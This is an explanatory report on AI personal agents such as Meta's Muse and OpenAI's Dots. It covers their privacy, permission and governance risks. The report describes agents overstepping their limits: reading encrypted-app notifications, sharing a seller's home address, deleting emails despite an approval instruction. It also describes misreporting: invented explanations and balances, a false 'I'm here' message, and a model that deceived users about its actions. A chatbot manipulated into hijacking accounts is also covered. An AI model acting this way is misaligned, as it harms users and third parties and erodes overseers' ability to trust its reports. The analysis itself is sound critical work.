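# AI assistants that act for people and influence them: risks and governance

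## What AI assistants are and how they affect the world

An AI assistant is software, built on a large language model, that converses with users in ordinary language and can carry out tasks for them. A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a given text plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and at first people mostly used them to get answers. Newer products, usually sold as "AI agents", also read their users' email, book their travel, fill in their forms and pay with their cards. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa are loose predecessors that handled a much narrower range of commands.

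### Two definitions

Researchers define AI assistants differently. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study led by Google DeepMind, defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people address in natural language and whose purpose is to "plan and execute sequences of actions" for its user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations.

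The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, defines AI assistants by how they converse. The full definition appears in *Advanced AI Assistants*, a note by the law firm Wiggin on the Institute's legal report. It covers apps or integrations that run on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), hold fluid conversations, can personalise heavily and take on "particular human-like roles" towards their users. It doesn't require the system to do anything except talk. The Institute's older, looser definition, in *How can (A)I help?*, mentioned taking actions for the user, but only as something an assistant might "potentially" do.

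Some systems clearly fit only one of the two definitions. A companion app that chats with someone every night about loneliness and politics, with no access to any account, fits the Institute's definition but not obviously DeepMind's. A brusque program that rebooks cancelled flights from a one-line request easily fits DeepMind's definition, but it has little or no human-like role. DeepMind's definition is useful for identifying what assistants do, and the Institute's for identifying how they affect the people talking to them. The big commercial products of late 2026 fit both.

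### How a language model comes to act

On its own, a language model only produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into action. Gilbert + Tobin's *Advanced AI personal assistants*, a law firm's summary of the DeepMind study, lists the parts:

- a prompt that sets the assistant's persona, goals and behaviour;
- a short-term memory of the current exchange and a long-term memory of earlier ones;
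- general knowledge that applies to any user;
- tools, which let the model's output do more than appear on a screen.

A tool can be a calendar search, a web browser or a payment service. Many tools work through a connector, a software link that lets the assistant read or operate another service. *AI assistants* (Smakman, 2024) describes two common routes: the assistant controls the user's web browser, or it uses a site's application programming interface (API), a channel the site keeps open for other programs.

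Suppose a user types, "Move my dentist's appointment to next week, but not in the morning." This is delegation, since the user hands over a task and the authority to carry it out. A typical assistant would then take roughly these steps.

1. The software assembles the model's input. It contains the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool, and whatever seems relevant from long-term memory (the name of the clinic, say, and a school run every Wednesday at half past three).
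2. The model writes a short plan: find the appointment, find free slots, pick one, rebook, update the calendar. It then writes a tool call, a line in a fixed format that requests a calendar search for "dentist".
3. The software runs the search through the calendar connector and adds the result to the input: Thursday, ten o'clock, with a booking reference.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes a new call, which opens the clinic's booking page. The page lists five free slots. Two are in the morning and one clashes with the school run, which leaves Tuesday at two and Friday at four.
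5. Rebooking changes something outside the conversation, so a cautious design stops here and asks the user. Meta's assistant Muse has a separate system for this, called Sentinel. As Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, describes it, Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet, distinguishes reading from writing, lets low-risk tasks through and asks before anything consequential.
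6. The user agrees to Tuesday. The model submits the form, and the clinic's site returns an error because another patient has just taken the slot. The error joins the input like any other result. The model plans again and proposes Friday.
7. The user agrees, the booking succeeds and the model updates the calendar. It then writes a plain confirmation instead of another tool call, and that ends the loop. The software may also store a note that this user prefers afternoons.

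A conventional program does a fixed job, whereas one that uses a language model can look up what it needs and finish a task, such as rebooking a dentist appointment, without step-by-step instructions. The Associated Press draws this distinction in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

The same freedom lets an early mistake affect later steps. If the calendar search in step 3 finds a child's orthodontist appointment and the model treats it as the right one, every later step may run perfectly and the result will still be wrong. Gabriel and colleagues expect the potential for accidents from badly specified or misread instructions to grow with an assistant's autonomy. Even the simple request in this example is ambiguous, because "not in the morning" doesn't specify whether noon is acceptable.

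### Direct action and indirect influence

Moving the booking is a direct action, a change that the assistant itself makes in the world. Other direct actions include sending a message, deleting a file and paying a bill.

The same errand also involves indirect influence, which is a change in what the user believes, wants or does that results from the assistant's words or its selection of options. For example, two slots suited the user, but the assistant put forward only one. Suppose it had also said that a dentist closer to home had better reviews and could see the user the next day, and the user had phoned that dentist and switched. The old clinic would have lost a patient even though the assistant had not operated any tool to make the switch.

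Approval checks are a safeguard on an assistant's direct actions, but they depend on what the assistant tells the person. For example, someone who approves an appointment for Tuesday at two is relying on the assistant's account of which slots exist and which ones clash. The more wrong or slanted that account is, the weaker the safeguard.

AI assistants can also influence people without carrying out tasks for them. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes a scenario from the Ada Lovelace Institute's legal work in which a user discusses politics and other subjects with an AI companion. The companion gradually reflects and reinforces one ideological stance, and the user's views drift towards intolerance. The scenario was invented to test the law, so it isn't evidence of how often such drift happens. It does show why influence is harder to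 police than an action such as a wrong booking, which leaves a record. After a hundred slightly slanted conversations, the user just appears to have changed their mind.

According to Gabriel and colleagues, the features that make assistants especially helpful (the ability to act, natural language, close personalisation) also leave people open to inappropriate influence. This is a reason to doubt that designers could remove the capacity for influence without making assistants less helpful.

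### The parties

The dentist errand involves more parties than the person who typed the request. The user delegates the task, a developer builds the underlying model, and a deployer runs the service that the user signs up for. "Provider" is the general word for the company that offers the assistant. Meta is both the developer and the deployer of Muse, which runs on Meta's own model, Muse Spark. In other cases, different companies fill these roles. Smakman notes that smaller companies build assistants for legal, financial or mental health advice on top of models from firms such as OpenAI. When one of those assistants gives bad advice, it may be unclear whether the fault lies in the model or in what the deployer did with it.

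The services that the assistant operates come next, in this example the calendar and the clinic's booking system. Muse's services include payment services such as Stripe's Link, which handles purchases.

The last group, and the easiest to forget, is people who never chose to deal with an assistant, such as a receptionist whose booking an assistant moves to Friday, a colleague whose email it reads and answers, or a seller with whom it negotiates for the buyer. They accepted no terms of service and may not know that an assistant is involved. Gabriel and colleagues ask designers to consider non-users as well as users, but non-users pay no subscription, so providers have less commercial reason to look after them.

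### Muse and Dots

Two launches in the autumn of 2026 brought assistants of this kind to a wide public. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released Muse in the United States on 8 September, for adults only. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a personal agent that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas unprompted. People can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It sends email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and makes payments. According to Constantin, it also remembers preferences between sessions and keeps working after the user closes the app. It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

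OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 29 September with Dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among its functions. Dots focused more on office work than Muse did and was available only to paying customers. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises an early test by the journalist Casey Newton, whose dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. The day before the launch, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better behaved.

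OpenAI at first restricted Dots to its Pro subscribers, then opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Plus users in the United States also gained Wallet, a feature for completing purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

The numbers for Muse are large, though they measure different things. Within weeks of the launch, over 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days* (Mendes, 2026) reports a count by the market-research firm Sensor Tower, and says only eleven apps had reached that mark before. In late October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Muse had more than 10 million users. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports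 that about a quarter of the people who had set up a Muse were using it daily, which would be roughly two and a half million.

Growth has sped up since. Sensor Tower data in 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026) show about 510,000 downloads a day over the thirty days to early December, up from about 260,000 a day in the first thirty days. About 70% of recent downloads came from outside the United States. The share of new users who still use Muse after seven days rose from 30% on 20 September to 45% on 4 December, about level with Facebook's 43%. The reach of over 700 million in the article's title is the bank Morgan Stanley's estimate of the connected population in the eight countries where Muse was then available, meaning people who could install the app rather than people who use it. None of those countries was in the European Union, where Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced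 the product on 7 December. No comparable user count for Dots seems to be public.

### Why people grant access

People let AI assistants act for them because the assistants are useful. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of everyday tasks that are easy but tedious, so people put them off. A dot detects an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. It finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. It monitors several websites for flats within a budget, or finds a clash in the volunteer rota for an event.

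The seller supplied these examples without a success rate. In 2024 Smakman found little evidence for the broader promises of higher productivity and better access to professional services. Newton's test is more independent, but it was limited and reflects one person's experience. The retention figures are probably the best sign that users find Muse worth having, though people also return to apps that do them little good.

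The examples do show that an assistant's benefit depends on its access. An assistant cannot catch a rise in a bill that it cannot see, or request a refund from a shop where it cannot log in. Accordingly, both Muse and Dots can reach email, logins and calendar events (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). Zuckerberg took users' willingness to connect email and calendars as a sign that they trust Muse's security. He may be right, but Muse does much less for people who refuse, so users who doubt its security might connect their accounts anyway.

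### Systemic risks

One assistant that steers one patient to a different dentist hardly matters. The same suggestion to millions of patients would remake a local market, and nobody need have intended it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Dilemmas and Regulation of Delegation* is concerned with effects on this scale. It lists eight risks, namely that assistants might:

- fail to deliver the lasting, widely shared economic benefits that their sellers promise;
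- endanger privacy and security far more than earlier digital technologies did;
- distort markets, weaken consumers and entrench monopolies;
- influence users' political views and understanding of the world in ways that are powerful and hard to detect;
- cause widespread loss of mental and practical skills;
- harm people's mental health and flourishing;
- lower the quality of some public and professional services;
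- unsettle the rules on quality, protection and liability that govern professionals.

The Institute has separately concluded that the law of England and Wales protects people too little against such harms. Most of the list is a forecast, and the evidence is stronger for some items than for others. Some cases supporting the worry about professional services were recorded before the current products existed. Smakman cites a mental health helpline's chatbot that gave harmful dieting advice to people with eating disorders, and a New York City chatbot that advised local business owners to do illegal things.

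## Personal data: what an assistant can read, infer and keep

A person can take a few seconds to connect an AI assistant to an email account that may hold fifteen years of correspondence. What happens to that correspondence depends on what the connector can open, what the assistant reads for a particular task, what the assistant or its provider stores, and what the provider may do with the stored copy. The permission screen mostly covers what the connector can open.

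### From the connection to the memory

One permission usually covers far more data than any one task needs, and it can cover a user's entire archive. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) collects press coverage reporting that Muse can work with the user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail on a Mac. Google's Gemini Deep Research can connect to Gmail, Drive and Chat. Users must first give permission, as PolitiFact pointed out in response to a November 2025 Instagram post that said Google had given its AI every email in people's accounts.

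Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) that an assistant with access to a credit card can reach all the card's past transactions. He expects it to take them in within a second. This access allows an assistant either to copy the whole history or to look up purchases as it needs them, and which it does depends on its design.

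Everything an assistant reads for a task enters the model's input, including personal details the task does not require. For example, rescheduling a dental appointment requires only the hours when the user is free next week, but a calendar search may also return the titles of other entries, such as "divorce lawyer, 11:00".

After a task ends, parts of the assistant's input can remain in the conversation history, in the provider's records and in long-term memory, which is typically a set of short notes that the software adds to later inputs. A note such as "prefers afternoons" is harmless, but "seeing a divorce lawyer" could reappear months later, while the assistant is drafting a message to the user's husband. Notes also tend to omit where the information came from, so an assistant that has kept only "moving out in March" cannot tell whether the user announced this to friends or confided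 it to the lawyer.

### What separate records reveal together

Suppose a user connects a calendar, a pharmacy account and a bank account to an assistant. The calendar has a Thursday marked "busy" every three weeks. The pharmacy has dispensed ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug. The bank statement shows hospital parking charges on several of those Thursdays. Each record alone could have an ordinary explanation, but together they suggest chemotherapy, which often causes nausea and often runs in three-week cycles.

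Weak clues add up fast, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 1 in 200 people like this user is having chemotherapy, the odds that the user is having it start at 1 to 199. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies those odds by how many times more common each record is among chemotherapy patients than among everyone else.

| Record | Dull explanation | How much more common among patients | Probability of chemotherapy from this record alone |
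|---|---|---|---|
| Busy every third Thursday | A shift pattern | 10 times | 5% |
| Ondansetron | A stomach bug | 20 times | 9% |
| Hospital parking | Visiting a relative | 15 times | 7% |

Anyone who saw only one of these records and concluded that the user had cancer would be wrong more than nine times in ten. With all three, the combined multiplier is 10 × 20 × 15 = 3,000, which makes the odds 3,000 to 199 and the probability of cancer about 94%.

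That figure is too high if the records overlap in what they reveal, because the multiplication assumes that they don't. The conclusion may also be about the wrong person. A woman who drives her father to his treatment and pays for his prescriptions would leave the same three records. The assistant would then attribute to her the condition of her father, who never signed up to use it.

An assistant can infer financial distress in the same way, for example if the user's pay drops by a third, a call with the mortgage lender appears in the calendar, and a repeat prescription goes uncollected. An employer, insurer or lender might care a great deal about either conclusion. The assistant can reach it without being asked to investigate, because a request to plan next month's spending gives it a good reason to connect the records. The user may be glad of this if the assistant then avoids booking a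 dinner for the day after treatment. But the illness appears in none of the original records, so deleting one of them may not delete the conclusion.

### Why permission app by app fits badly

On phones and computers, users mostly grant permissions one app at a time. This works tolerably when a pharmacy app holds pharmacy data and uses it to fill prescriptions. But a user can approve three connections for an assistant separately without being told what the three reveal together. Some permissions also expose data from other apps. For example, software that can read notifications can read some of what other apps display in them.

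Muse, Meta's AI agent, reminded a Meta employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She was using Muse on her own phone and had not knowingly given it access to other apps. A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Paul (2026) reported the case in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters investigation that drew on more than two dozen internal posts.

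Reuters tried to reproduce the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with accessibility tools, which Apple provides to help people with disabilities use their computers. Both times it bypassed Meta's own connector tool and relied on permissions from the initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone, which *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. Because the testers asked for the messages, the test shows that Muse could read them but not how often it does so unasked.

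Signal's encryption protects a message on its way between two phones. Once the receiving phone displays the text, any software with permission to read notifications or the screen can read it, so nobody had to break the encryption. Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Even someone who did tap "allow" for notifications may not have realised that the permission covered Signal messages.

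The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity describes the problem better than a list of permissions can. It holds that the norms of the setting in which someone shares information govern where it may go next. A doctor may tell a surgeon about a patient's lump, for example, but not the patient's employer. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, what kind of information it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Under this theory, an assistant may use a pharmacy record to remind its user about a refill but may not include it in a draft email to the user's manager, even though it has permission to read the record.

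Data minimisation, an old principle of European data protection law, is a simpler rule. It means collecting, using and keeping only the data that a purpose requires. For the dentist errand, the assistant would read the free hours in the calendar but not the titles of entries, give the clinic a time without a reason, and discard the rest. Muse's design partly supports this. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can separate permission to read from permission to make changes, and can limit permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

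How much data minimisation restricts an assistant depends on how the purpose is defined. It rules out nearly everything in the calendar if the purpose is to move an appointment, but almost nothing if the purpose is to help the user with whatever comes up. An assistant that offers ideas unprompted always has a reason to keep reading. The rule therefore limits the assistant only if someone applies it task by task.

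### The columnist's messages and Apple's new controls

In late September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, posted screenshots in which Muse asked him about a conversation he was having in Messages, Apple's texting app. Aten said he had not given Muse access. In the exchange, which Tsai reproduces from The Verge, Muse replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." When Aten asked how it had received the previews, it had no good answer.

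Meta denied that Muse had read anything without consent. Its spokesperson Andy Stone called the integration "entirely opt-in". A user would have to turn on a Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app bypass most of the system's protections for private data. Aten said he had not turned on either one.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, the Mac developer Manton Reece (2026) tested whether Meta's account was technically plausible. He added code to his own app that tried to open the Messages database, and macOS refused because the app lacked Full Disk Access. When he tried to go through Terminal, which might already have that access, macOS showed a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse's story about notifications was made up, and he was fairly sure that Muse does not read the database without permission. He also thought it very hard to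 work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

Reece's tests are convincing about the database, but they didn't cover another route that the Reuters testers later used to get message text on a Mac, with screenshots and accessibility tools. That route also needs permission, and nobody has shown that Muse used it on Aten's computer. If it did, both sides could be right, because Aten would not have switched on the Messages connector and Muse would not have opened the database. Muse's own explanation is weak evidence either way, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible account that may not match what the software did. A log of what Muse opened, and when, would have been far better evidence.

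On 2 October, Apple announced that users would have to take explicit action before an app could get Full Disk Access. Apple had created the setting for uses such as backup. It warned that some developers' use of the setting could expose people's mail, messages, files and web history, and that users might not fully understand the risk. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that the company didn't give a date or describe how the controls would work. Apple also didn't name any developers.

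A test version of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, changes how users give apps access to their files. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button now offers a choice of folders, according to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). To give the app access to the whole disk, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter a password.

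Apple also split a broader permission that had let an app control other apps, send email and record the screen. One part now covers assistive technology and the other covers automation. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) connects this change to AI assistants as well. With the automation permission, a user could allow access to Mail but not to Messages, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026).

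This second change looks more useful against the route that the Reuters testers found, but permissions that users granted earlier stay in force. People who set up Muse before the update remain as exposed as they were unless they change those permissions in the settings. Tsai adds that an app cannot request specific folders from macOS or check which ones it can access. It has to guide the user through changing the settings manually, and some providers may find it easier to guide people past the warnings and have them grant full access. None of this affects notifications on Android.

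### Friends, relatives and colleagues

The sister in the Signal case had chosen an encrypted service, but Muse read her message because of a setting on someone else's phone. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, says in Grantham-Philips that an assistant that reads an inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". Apple's October notice made a similar point about communication apps. Meta says that Muse learns about users and the people they interact with from public information and "from what you've chosen to share", but the user makes that choice even when the information is about a friend.

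Requiring every correspondent's consent before an assistant opens an email would make assistants nearly useless, and people have always been free to show their letters to a secretary. But a secretary works for one person or office and forgets things, while a large provider has assistants in millions of mailboxes. If five friends of someone without an account each connect their email, the provider's computers may handle five partial sets of information about that person. Meta says it keeps each user's information secure and gives each Muse its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, which should keep the five sets separate, but the person without an account has no way to check.

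Only the account holder can delete a conversation or switch off memory, and the friend may also not know that there is anything to delete. This is harder to avoid at work, where staff can't easily stop using the office chat. Dots can work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, where a colleague might mention a miscarriage to explain a missed deadline. The most practical protection is probably for assistants to leave other people's details out of long-term memory unless a task depends on them. The user would lose some convenience, such as having the assistant remember a friend's nut allergy.

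### What the provider may use, and what deletion undoes

Meta and OpenAI both run their assistants on cloud computers that they control. Axios reports that Meta may use the queries people send to its models by default, although users can turn this off. That use could include training later models. Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company was exploring commerce that could bring in more revenue. The absence of adverts in Muse does not rule out using information from Muse to inform adverts elsewhere. Users can delete their message history and some other information.

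With Dots, the main choice about memory is whether to share it with ChatGPT. Users can turn sharing off, but Grantham-Philips notes that this does not automatically delete information the assistant has already received. People can ask OpenAI to show, correct or delete their personal information, though their rights depend on where they live. Users therefore have reason to check Muse's default on queries and OpenAI's memory switch before connecting anything, because changing these settings later mainly affects how data is handled from then on.

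Each way of withdrawing leaves something behind:

- Disconnecting an account stops new reading through that connector. Notes and messages that already contain the data can remain, and as the Signal test showed, another permission may still reach the same app.
- Deleting a conversation removes the transcript. It need not remove a memory note that the assistant made from it, or a conclusion drawn from several sources.
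- Deleting the memory does nothing about information that the assistant has passed to other people.
- Opting out of training doesn't remove what an existing model has already learned.

Closing the account may not be enough either. In late 2025, before Muse existed, a Meta spokesperson told PolitiFact that Meta AI could still use people's past public data after they deleted their Meta accounts. That answer concerned public posts rather than private mail, so it may not apply to Muse. Bagheri says of assistants in general that there is "no taking back" what they have seen, and how developers store old data can be unclear.

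The virtual machine separates one user's data from another's. It runs on Meta's infrastructure, so it offers much less protection against Meta. At launch, Meta said it was working on a confidential version in which it could not see what happens inside the user's workspace. It said it aimed to release that version by the end of 2026.

Outsiders could also steal the data an assistant handles. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle found that a program already running on a user's Mac could change a hidden Muse setting and send dictation to an attacker's server. According to Tsai, the attacker could then capture spoken requests and the digital token that unlocks the victim's Muse account. The attacker would first need access to the computer, but a single token could then expose far more than one app's data.

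### Data that seems to belong to someone else

Several of the posts Reuters reviewed describe Muse telling employees things that seemed to be about strangers. It messaged them about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered. One man was getting weather and tide reports for fishing when Muse added that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the balances were another user's.

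Meta replied that many of these messages were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made them up, and said it had already dealt with them. According to a member of Meta's Superintelligence team cited by Constantin, built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations between sessions, and it seemed to respond by inventing messages, with an unfortunate bias towards finances, security and safety. Reuters could not establish whether the information was real.

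Language models easily invent figures that are exact to the cent, so such precision does not prove a leak. Meta can check more easily than any outsider whether a connected account held those balances that day. If one did, the separation between users failed, which would be much more serious than inventing the figures. If none did, no stranger lost any privacy, but the employee still had no way to know that. The posts can't show how common either problem is, because many came from a group that exists for reporting faults, and there is no count of the messages that went right.

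An assistant can also disclose real information to the wrong person. For example, Muse gave a user's home address to a Facebook Marketplace buyer under a permission whose scope the user had misunderstood.

### Assistants that protect privacy

The abilities that make assistants a threat to privacy might also help protect it. People rarely read privacy policies, and they face so many consent requests that many give up and accept everything. A personalised privacy assistant would learn what its user minds sharing and answer cookie banners and data requests accordingly. Its answers would not become less careful as requests piled up, and they could be more selective than "accept all".

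In *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025) asked what would make people accept such an assistant. They held one focus group with 11 experts, mostly lawyers, and four with a total of 26 potential users recruited through a Dutch law faculty. All five groups discussed an imaginary assistant called TamagotchIA, which would learn from its user's behaviour and stated preferences.

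Participants liked the idea. They expected to save time in the long run, to better understand what they were consenting to, and to be harder to manipulate. They mostly agreed that the assistant should start from preferences that users set themselves. They disagreed about whether it should also learn from behaviour, which some thought would make it more effective and others found intrusive. The users wanted a kill switch that would carry out deletion requests quickly, regular reports on what the assistant had shared and with whom, and no automatic decisions without their approval.

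The last demand is in tension with the first benefit, because an assistant that asks before every decision brings back much of the tedium it was supposed to remove. A reasonable compromise would be for users to set firm rules in advance and for the assistant to ask only about unfamiliar cases. But this depends on people knowing their own preferences, and participants worried that those who understand privacy least would answer the setup questions badly.

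The study cannot show that a privacy assistant would work, because it measured attitudes to a product that nobody could try, among people with unusually close ties to legal education. It does identify the most important condition for general-purpose products, which is who provides the assistant. Participants considered both public and commercial providers and wanted to avoid a monopoly. One expert feared that people might come to rely on such assistants so much that they could not realistically do without one.

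A privacy assistant from a company that profits from personal data would have to refuse requests from its own maker. An independent assistant that stored a short list of preferences on the user's device, and didn't need to read the user's email, could claim much more credibly to protect the user. It would also need to work across devices and websites. The experts and users both noted that companies have no common standard for handling consent, so the assistant has to interpret each company's cookie banner separately.

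## Permission to act: messages, account changes and mistakes

An assistant that only reads a user's email can leak what it finds or recall it incorrectly. One that can also send messages and make changes may agree to a sale in the user's name, change the address on a bank account or delete ten years of correspondence. Other people may act on the result before the user learns of it. The extent of these risks depends on the assistant's authority, which is often broader than the user thinks.

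### How authority passes to the assistant

The crudest way to let an assistant act for a user is to give it the user's password. It logs in as the user, so the bank or shop treats the visit as the account owner's. The assistant can then do whatever the owner can, which usually includes changing the password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as already common. Its main objection is the loss of accountability. If money goes to the wrong place, nobody can tell from the bank's records whether the user or the assistant sent it. An assistant that runs on the user's computer under the user's login creates the same problem.

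A connector is usually safer. Many connectors use OAuth, a standard way to give one program limited access to an account on another service. The user clicks "connect" and lands on the email company's login page. The company checks the password, lists the access the assistant is requesting, such as reading and sending messages, and asks the user to agree. If the user agrees, the company issues a token, a long string of characters that the assistant's software attaches to every later request. The assistant never sees the password, and the user can cancel the token without changing the password. But an ordinary token works for anyone who obtains it, and NIST warns that people often leave tokens unprotected in settings files and logs.

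The token determines what the email company will accept. The assistant's provider adds rules about when the assistant may use the token. In Muse, the Sentinel system enforces these rules, and users shape them by answering approval prompts. "Allow once" permits the action on the screen, while "Always allow" creates a standing rule that permits actions of that kind without further prompts.

### Why the recorded permission is wider than the intended one

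People grant permission for a purpose, such as dealing with strangers who ask about a second-hand keyboard. The software instead records a category of action, such as sending messages on Facebook Marketplace, which allows the assistant to send "Come to my flat at nine tonight" as well as "Yes, it's still available".

Narrower permission categories help only up to a point, because whether a message is acceptable often depends on its content, recipient and timing. A seller might give her address to a buyer who has paid and is coming at noon, but not to someone who writes at eleven at night without giving a name. A permission screen that listed all such conditions would be unreadable.

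Permissions can also combine to allow more than the user intended. A user may enter an address so that the assistant can plan a pickup, and separately let it answer messages. Together, these permissions let the assistant send the address to strangers, though neither looks like consent to that. Standing permissions also persist, so a rule that someone accepted when selling a keyboard may still apply six months later when they list a child's bicycle.

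### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, ran into all of this in late September 2026, after he listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the enquiries as an experiment. Grantham-Philips reported the case for the Associated Press, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the messages the Guardian published.

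Robb entered his address as the pickup location. Muse then offered him two options for Marketplace messages, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He picked "Allow Always", thinking that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he later went through the activity with Meta and learned that the permission covered a reply template containing his address.

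On a Saturday, a buyer asked whether the keyboard was still for sale. The table lists what happened next and the safeguard that would have stopped each step.

| What Muse did | Why it could | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "Yep still available!" | "Allow Always" covered replies, and Robb wanted this one | Nothing needed to |
| Agreed a price | Accepting an offer was just another reply | A separate confirmation before any deal |
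| Sent Robb's address | The reply template contained it | A lock on the address until Robb approved this buyer and a time |
| Wrote "yep I'm here!" when the buyer arrived | The permission covered the message whether or not it was true | A rule that only Robb answers questions about where Robb is |
| Apologised an hour later for having been "tied up" | The same permission still applied | An alert to Robb, and a pause in replies, once the pickup failed |

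The buyer had brought his wife and daughter and waited about 20 minutes. Robb was out and knew nothing about it. The first message he wrote himself reached the buyer a day later.

If the assistant had checked with Robb once before agreeing to a price, none of the evening's problems would have happened, since they all followed from the deal. Blocking it from sharing his address matters more, though, because Robb could have apologized and backed out of the sale, but he couldn't take back his address once a stranger knew it.

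The message "Yep I'm here!" was a different sort of failure, because no permission setting checks whether a message is true. Muse wrote what a seller in that position would plausibly write, without knowing where Robb was. A label showing that an AI wrote the messages would at least have warned the buyer, who thought throughout that he was talking to Robb. Robb had assumed the messages would be labeled, because Meta owns Muse, Marketplace and Messenger.

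David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". That may well be accurate, but it isn't reassuring, because a stranger turned up at Robb's building even though the controls worked as Meta had built them. Muse gave Robb another explanation, that it had wrongly treated the pickup location and the automatic replies as permission to share the address. A model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, so what Robb learned from going through the activity with Meta deserves more weight. Robb says Meta will make the prompt clearer. That should help, but even a user who fully understands "always" can't foresee every message that permission will cover.

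Clearer wording also wouldn't have prevented two later errors. On another listing, Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was a mistake. Robb also told Muse to stop giving out his address, then asked friends to test it. By his account, it gave the address to five people.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta lost emails in a similar way. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that she asked her assistant to recommend messages for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway. Axios names her as Summer Yue and describes the lost items as files on her Mac. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run themselves. Meta later modelled Muse on it, according to Paul.

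"Wait for my approval" was one sentence in the model's input, and models sometimes fail to take everything in their input into account. In a long task, the software may also shorten older parts of the conversation to make room, which can remove an instruction. Whatever went wrong in Yue's case, the software that carried out the deletions evidently didn't check for her approval, or it would have refused.

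The reliable fix is not to give the assistant the power to delete messages. With read-only access, it can still list messages to delete, and the user, or a simple program that waits for the user's click, can delete them. Robb's friends found the same weakness in relying on instructions. He had told Muse to keep his address private, but Muse still had the address and could send it.

Yue knew far more about these systems than most customers do, and she had given a sensible instruction, so better warnings to users seem unlikely to solve the problem.

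### Four causes of harm

Incidents like these have several causes, and each needs its own remedy.

**Ambiguous instructions.** "Clean up my inbox" could mean archiving newsletters or deleting them. A better model will guess right more often, but some requests don't include enough information to tell what the user meant. The assistant should then ask, as a human secretary would, at least when a wrong guess would do damage.

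An assistant has **excessive permission** when it can do more than its job requires. Techdirt's *Whoops* (2026) relays a 404 Media report on hackers who said they had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to change the email address on each one. Whoever controls that address can usually reset the password. Accounts taken over at the time included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. If the hackers' story is right, they needed no technical skill, because the chatbot could change a crucial account detail and no check outside the conversation forced it to verify who was asking.

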